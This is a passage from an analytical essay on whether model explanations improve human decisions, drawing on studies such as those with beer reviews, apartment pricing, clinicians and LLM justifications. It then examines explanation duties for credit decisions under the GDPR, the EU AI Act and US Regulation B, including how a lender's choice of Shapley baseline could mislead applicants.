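Bansal and colleagues designed an experiment so that people and the model could correct each other. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people (84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions). Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was either a set of influential words highlighted by LIME or a phrase picked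 by a person. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the model's answer and confidence they reached 89%, better than either people or the model alone. With highlighted words as well, they reached 88%. In the other two tasks, working with the model also helped, but explanations added no significant benefit. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. Phrases picked by a person did not help significantly either, so poor explanations from LIME were probably not the main problem.

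The average across many experiments is only slightly more favourable. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of people doing classification tasks. Adding explanations to a model's predictions improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. For the people judging beer reviews, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, that would be a gain of less than half a percentage point.

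Even this estimate may be too high, because the studies with a low risk of bias found an effect of 0.05, which was not statistically significant, while those with a high risk found 0.28. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimate was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. People who had a model with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no model, but most of that benefit seems to come from the model's predictions.

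### When people can see the model itself

People have also had trouble with a model they could read directly, so unfaithful explanations cannot be the whole reason for these weak results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's predictions and its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the same predictions without the weights. The model used either two features or eight.

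People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. With 1,250 people, the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000 between these groups.

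The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Seeing the bathroom weight apparently did not make them question whether a third bathroom adds that much value to a one-bedroom apartment.

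Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. They also thought people might have kept their own estimates close to the guess they had just made of the model's prediction. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made a difference. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who could see the weights corrected the model less when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant among those who were warned.

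In a pilot study for the third experiment, people who had seen the two weights gave estimates closer to the model's predictions even before they saw those predictions, probably because they had learned the formula. Another danger, then, is that people who learn a model's formula may be less useful as an independent check on it.

These experiments used one simple model and people with no expertise in real estate, but they show that a faithful explanation of a model is not enough to make people use the model well.

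### Clinicians and a biased model

Medical staff have more expertise, and an explanation might help them notice that a model is using the wrong evidence. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians from 13 American states. The clinicians read short cases, with chest X-rays, about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without a model, their accuracy was 73.0%. They also saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians saw image explanations with the predictions.

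| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. But even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

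The explanations did contain evidence of the problem. They explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This is worrying for anyone who expects a doctor to catch a model's shortcuts by looking at a map beside each prediction. To do that, the doctor has to recognise that the highlighted area is irrelevant, conclude that the prediction is unreliable, and reach the right diagnosis without it.

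Other medical studies have had mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding saliency maps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

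The same review describes a study of 118 people in which counterfactual explanations did better than two other kinds on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that does not improve their decisions.

### Language models that justify their answers

A language model usually gives reasons with its answer, but these are often arguments for the answer, not an account of how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such reasons affect people. They had 308 people answer difficult factual questions using prepared answers from a fictional language model, half of which were wrong. Each prepared answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

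| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, though people opened a source only about a quarter of the time. Overall accuracy was low because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between the rows matter more than the percentages.

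Adding an explanation to the sources increased agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. One reason may be that people check less when they have an explanation to read. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people checking facts looked at the underlying evidence less often when they had a written explanation, though they still looked at the evidence when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

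Written reasoning might be more useful than a short justification, because people can follow the steps. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each group had 25 people, and each person saw four right and four wrong answers.

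| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not really support their conclusion that written reasoning is persuasive without being informative, and that only the two-sided arguments improved people's judgement. People who saw the written reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 7 points, but each figure is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of that size could be chance.

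The experiment is more convincing about what people find helpful. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the written reasoning. But another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote that argument afterwards, so the argument played no part in producing the answer.

Two other studies suggest that people respond to how convincing an explanation is. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, without a meaningful gain in accuracy. People took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust in a chain of reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed.

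### Why the benefits are small, and what might increase them

Overload is a good explanation for the apartment results. People who could see all eight of the model's weights did worst at guessing its predictions, following them and estimating prices. But it can hardly explain why highlighting a few words did not help people judge beer reviews.

Overreliance is more widespread. Some people seem to treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the answer is good. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 28 participants wrote that they had submitted a different answer from the model's when it gave no explanation. This does not show why reading the explanation fails to correct this behavior.

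The most convincing reason explanations often don't help is that most of them show why the model made a prediction, while someone deciding whether to accept it needs to know if it is correct. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely make a person and a model perform better together because they do not help people verify the answer. If a model highlights "superb" in a beer review, the reader still has to read the rest to find out whether the review is positive.

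An explanation helps when people can use it to check the answer. In the experiment with factual questions, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answer said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, but that will not help with a wrong answer whose explanation is consistent.

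Researchers have tested several remedies:

- **Asking for an estimate first.** Visible weights did no measurable harm in the apartment experiment that did this. It takes extra time, though, and requires people who can make a reasonable estimate themselves.
- **Warning about unusual cases.** This worked for the apartments, where the researchers already knew which ones were unusual. In real use, software would have to detect them, and a model can also be wrong about an ordinary case.
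- **Making people stop and think** before they accept a prediction. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, such measures reduce overreliance without making people better at choosing when to rely on the model.
- **Giving both sides when the model is unsure.** Bansal and colleagues found that people then agreed with the model less often when its confidence was low, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a prediction does not supply the right answer.

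Giving people sources is currently the approach with the best evidence for questions of fact, but there may be no equivalent to a source for predicting whether a borrower will repay. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

### Finding faults and contesting decisions

Explanations seem more useful when people are examining a model than when they are deciding one case after another. Researchers noticed a danger in the pneumonia data because of the asthma rule, and engineers who could read the manhole model helped correct its records. LIME helped graduate students notice that a classifier was using snow to recognise wolves. These people had time to study the model, knew something about the subject or about machine learning, and were looking for faults. Much of this evidence comes from individual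 projects with no comparison group, so it shows that explanations can help developers but not how often they do.

In the apartment study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the weights that the model would overprice it. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. But seeing the same weights did not help their participants correct the model's error.

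The form of explanation also matters. An expert can disagree with what a weight or a rule shows about the model, whereas a saliency map requires much more interpretation. In the experiment with captioned images, people who used saliency maps did little better than guessing.

It is harder to say whether a readable model serves people better than an explained black box. The apartment experiments compared a visible model with the same model hidden, not with an explained black box. Haag notes that most studies in the meta-analysis used post-training explanations, and leaves the comparison with interpretable models to future research. A readable model is clearly better for someone who needs to predict what it will do, and probably better for someone checking it before use. There is little reason yet to expect it to lead to better decisions in individual cases too.

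We also learn little from measures of accuracy about whether people can contest decisions. An applicant who is refused a loan needs to find a mistake, such as an outdated income figure, and show that correcting it would change the result. They can do this without becoming a better judge of loans. They could work it out on paper with the invented lender's formula. If the lender used a black box with explanations instead, they might find the same mistake, but they would need the lender to run the model again. This seems a real advantage of readable models, although it depends on whether applicants can follow the formula and whether the lender has to listen to them.

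## What does the law require, and can either approach meet it?

The invented lender refuses an applicant with adequate income and high debt, who scores 30 against a cut-off of 35. The explanation the lender must give depends on where the applicant lives. In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of certain decisions that software makes about them. In the United States, lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they used software. Neither set of rules requires a particular type of model, so a lender may use a black box if it can explain the result properly.

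### Automated decisions in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies can make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The applicant can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h).

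The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the judgment calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment, but the company replied that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more.

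An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in 2019. The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not allow her to understand her score. The City of Vienna was supposed to enforce the ruling but decided that the company had disclosed enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK then took the city to court. By then there was also a contradiction to explain, because the information she had received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

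The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check this information.

The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and easily understood form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough, because a person may not understand it well enough to contest the result. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. The CJEU added that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is close to the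 counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The Vienna court had also asked whether the explanation must let the person verify it, but the CJEU did not require this. CK could use her general right of access to check her data and obtain the credit profile, and the company would have to explain why that profile differed from what it had told her. But she would have to rely on the company, or on an authority that examined it, to know whether the explanation was true.

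A company cannot avoid these requirements by calling its model a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the applicant's rights and decides how much to disclose to them. The applicant may still not see the formula. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a rule that settles the matter in advance.

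### The AI Act and its postponed deadlines

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's credit. Under Article 13, the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed, must make it transparent enough for the *deployer*, which uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions. In the loan example, a software company would owe this duty to the lender.

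According to the text of Article 86 reproduced in *EU AI Act*, an applicant can obtain from the lender "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this covers decisions in which a human takes part. A loan officer who refuses someone partly because of a model's score could therefore owe an explanation. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already give the person the same right, so it will probably matter most for decisions made partly by a human.

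The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, the part of the Act that contains Article 13 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement among these uses. For high-risk systems covered by EU product safety laws, it applies from 2 August 2028.

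It is less clear whether Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation, applies yet. It is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026, so the right appears to be in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed to December 2027. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system until then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit. Until a court or regulator settles this, an applicant whose case falls under the GDPR would do better to rely on the GDPR.

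### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower but more specific duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an applicant to give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under the rule, as reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, it is not enough to tell applicants that they did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score.

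The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and to include every factor that was a principal reason. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. It must name a principal reason such as the age of a car even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB thinks listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

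The comment also describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Any other method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable.

These methods assume that each factor has its own points. The invented lender's formula does not quite fit that assumption, because it gives a 40-point bonus for income and low debt together. Suppose the lender uses Shapley values, starting from an applicant with neither feature, and the four kinds of applicant are equally common. Only applicants with both features pass.

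| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant's points | 20 | 0 |
| Average among approved applicants | 40 | 30 |
| Average among all applicants | 15 | 10 |

Compared with approved applicants, this applicant is 30 points short on debt and 20 short on income. Compared with all applicants, they are 10 points short on debt and 5 ahead on income. Both methods rank debt as the main reason for refusal, but a lender using the first might also cite income, even though the applicant's income is adequate. The 20-point income shortfall is income's half of the bonus, which the applicant lost only because of their debt.

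#### The withdrawn guidance

For a few years the CFPB also had guidance on complex models. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), a May 2022 circular said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if they then cannot give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a reason on the regulator's sample form is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal reason for the decision.

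The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. They were among dozens of documents it withdrew that day, and Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the agency's notice that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". Lenders must still state accurate reasons for a refusal, even if they cannot work out why their model produced it, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted.

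Regulation B changed in July 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) does not list the duty to give reasons among the changes. The most important change removes the "effects test", under which a seemingly neutral policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately affected a protected group. This probably makes accurate reasons more valuable to borrowers, because a claim of discrimination under the regulation now depends more on why a lender refused someone and less on the pattern of its decisions.

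### What the applicant could check or contest

The lender could explain its refusal using the surrogate, a counterfactual from the real model, or the exact formula. All three point to debt, but some are more useful to the applicant than others.

| Explanation | What the applicant learns | What they can check | What they can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, 40 × I + 30 × D | Income earned 40 points and debt earned none | Whether the lender recorded their debt correctly | The debt record |
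| Counterfactual from the real model | With low debt, the lender would have approved them | The debt record, and the claim itself if they reapply with less debt | The debt record, and whether debt should decide the case |
| Exact formula and cut-off | 10 + 20 = 30, and low debt would add 50 | The whole calculation | All of the above, and the size of the bonus or the cut-off |

In the United States, a letter that gives only "amount of debt" as the reason would probably be sufficient, and the lender could get that reason from any of the three. The surrogate produces the right factor partly by luck, since its score of 40 for this applicant would have led to approval. A surrogate can also rely on a factor the real model never uses, as ProPublica's formula for COMPAS may have done with race, and a letter based on that factor would break the rule.

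Sending the surrogate's numbers to the applicant would work less well in the EU, because numbers that add up to a passing score cannot explain a refusal. CK made this complaint about the information she received. The counterfactual is also a post-training explanation, but it comes from running the model that made the decision, and it has the form the CJEU suggested. A lender with a black box can therefore meet the European standard, at least in simple cases like this one.

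The exact formula gives the applicant the most information, but sending it without an explanation might not satisfy the law. It has only four terms, so a court might not consider it complex, yet many applicants would not know what to do with 40 × I × D. Sending an insurer's additive model with thousands of heat maps and no explanation would surely not satisfy the law. An interpretable model's legal advantage is that the lender's staff can read it and write a short explanation that they know to be true.

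### When the explainer has something to lose

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, by Bordt and colleagues, argues that lawmakers should not assume, as we have so far, that the lender is honest. A refused applicant wants grounds to challenge the decision, but the explanation is chosen by the lender, who wants to avoid a challenge. Post-training methods offer many explanations for the same decision, so an authority has no single correct one to check the lender's against.

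The loan model is small enough to show how this works. Here are the applicant's Shapley values from three starting points:

| Starting point | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant with neither feature | +20 | 0 |
| Average applicant | +15 | −20 |
| Applicant with both features | 0 | −50 |

Every row is correct. A lender that doesn't want to reveal how heavily it penalises debt can use the first row, where debt appears to carry no penalty. With dozens of related features, it would have far more rows to choose from. Slack and colleagues built models that deceive LIME and SHAP, and a dishonest lender could do the same.

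The usual reply is that the law requires reasons people can use, not a full account of the mechanism, and the texts support this. American lenders don't have to explain how a factor affected the decision, and the European guidelines that the CJEU quotes don't require companies to disclose the full algorithm. If the lender writes that the applicant's debt was too high and that low debt would have led to approval, the applicant can correct a wrong record or reapply later without knowing about the bonus.

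That reply is a good defence of short explanations, but it does not address the complaint about biased ones. A reason can be usable and still misleading, and both legal systems require the real reason. This requirement limits the lender's choice more than the table suggests, since a letter based on the first row would leave out the principal reason for the refusal. The limit is clear here because there is only one obstacle. If an applicant had twenty mediocre features, a lender could probably defend several different lists of four.

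An interpretable model reduces this freedom but does not remove it. The lender still writes the letter, and it may have chosen its formula over many equally accurate ones because it was happy to state the resulting reasons. But once the formula is fixed, an authority can calculate the score of 30 for itself.

Outside checks are therefore the better protection in both cases. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can obtain all the information they need from a company. They could test a counterfactual by changing one entry and running the model again, or test the model's decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues advise. But someone usually has to complain first and keep pursuing the case. CK won a final ruling in 2019, and in 2025 the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her.

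### When the lender does not control the model

The lender can only explain what it has access to. Jankov and Piernot observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. The decision may come from a chain of models, data sources and business rules that belong to different companies. The organisation's logs often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the threshold. The supplier may also have replaced the model since, in which case even an honest company may be unable to establish which configuration produced the result.

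Suppose the invented lender keeps its readable formula but rents a language model to extract each applicant's debts from bank statements. The model counts a debt that the applicant has already repaid, so the formula receives "high debt" and returns 30. The formula explains the refusal exactly, but the mistake is in its input. To find the mistake, the applicant needs the figure the model extracted and the statement it came from. The lender can provide both if it kept them, and it can correct the error without knowing anything about the model's activations. But it would need the supplier's help to find out why the model misread the statement and whether the model is misreading other people's statements.

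The law deals with part of this problem by placing the duty to explain a score on the company that calculates it, which understands the calculation. The phone operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, refused CK a contract. But the CJEU had held in an earlier case, *SCHUFA*, that a score can itself count as the automated decision, so the duty can fall on the company that produced it. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this happens when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

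American law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when the refusal is based on a score bought from another company. Under the CFPB's comment, just passing on the key factors behind that score does not meet this requirement. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* reports that the 2022 circular made lenders responsible even when third parties supplied their models. The circular is no longer in effect, but Regulation B still requires the lender to give the reasons, with no exception for cases where a supplier refuses to disclose them.

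Article 13 of the AI Act is meant to help by requiring suppliers to give their customers what they need to interpret a system. But it will not apply to credit models until December 2027, while Article 86 may already require lenders to explain decisions based on those models. Until Article 13 applies, a lender has to get this help by contract. At a minimum, it needs notice when the model changes, a record of the version and threshold used for each decision, and the ability to rerun the old version if an applicant complains.

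An interpretable model solves the problem only if the lender can inspect it. A simple scoring system that a supplier keeps on its own servers is as much a black box to the lender as COMPAS is to the courts.
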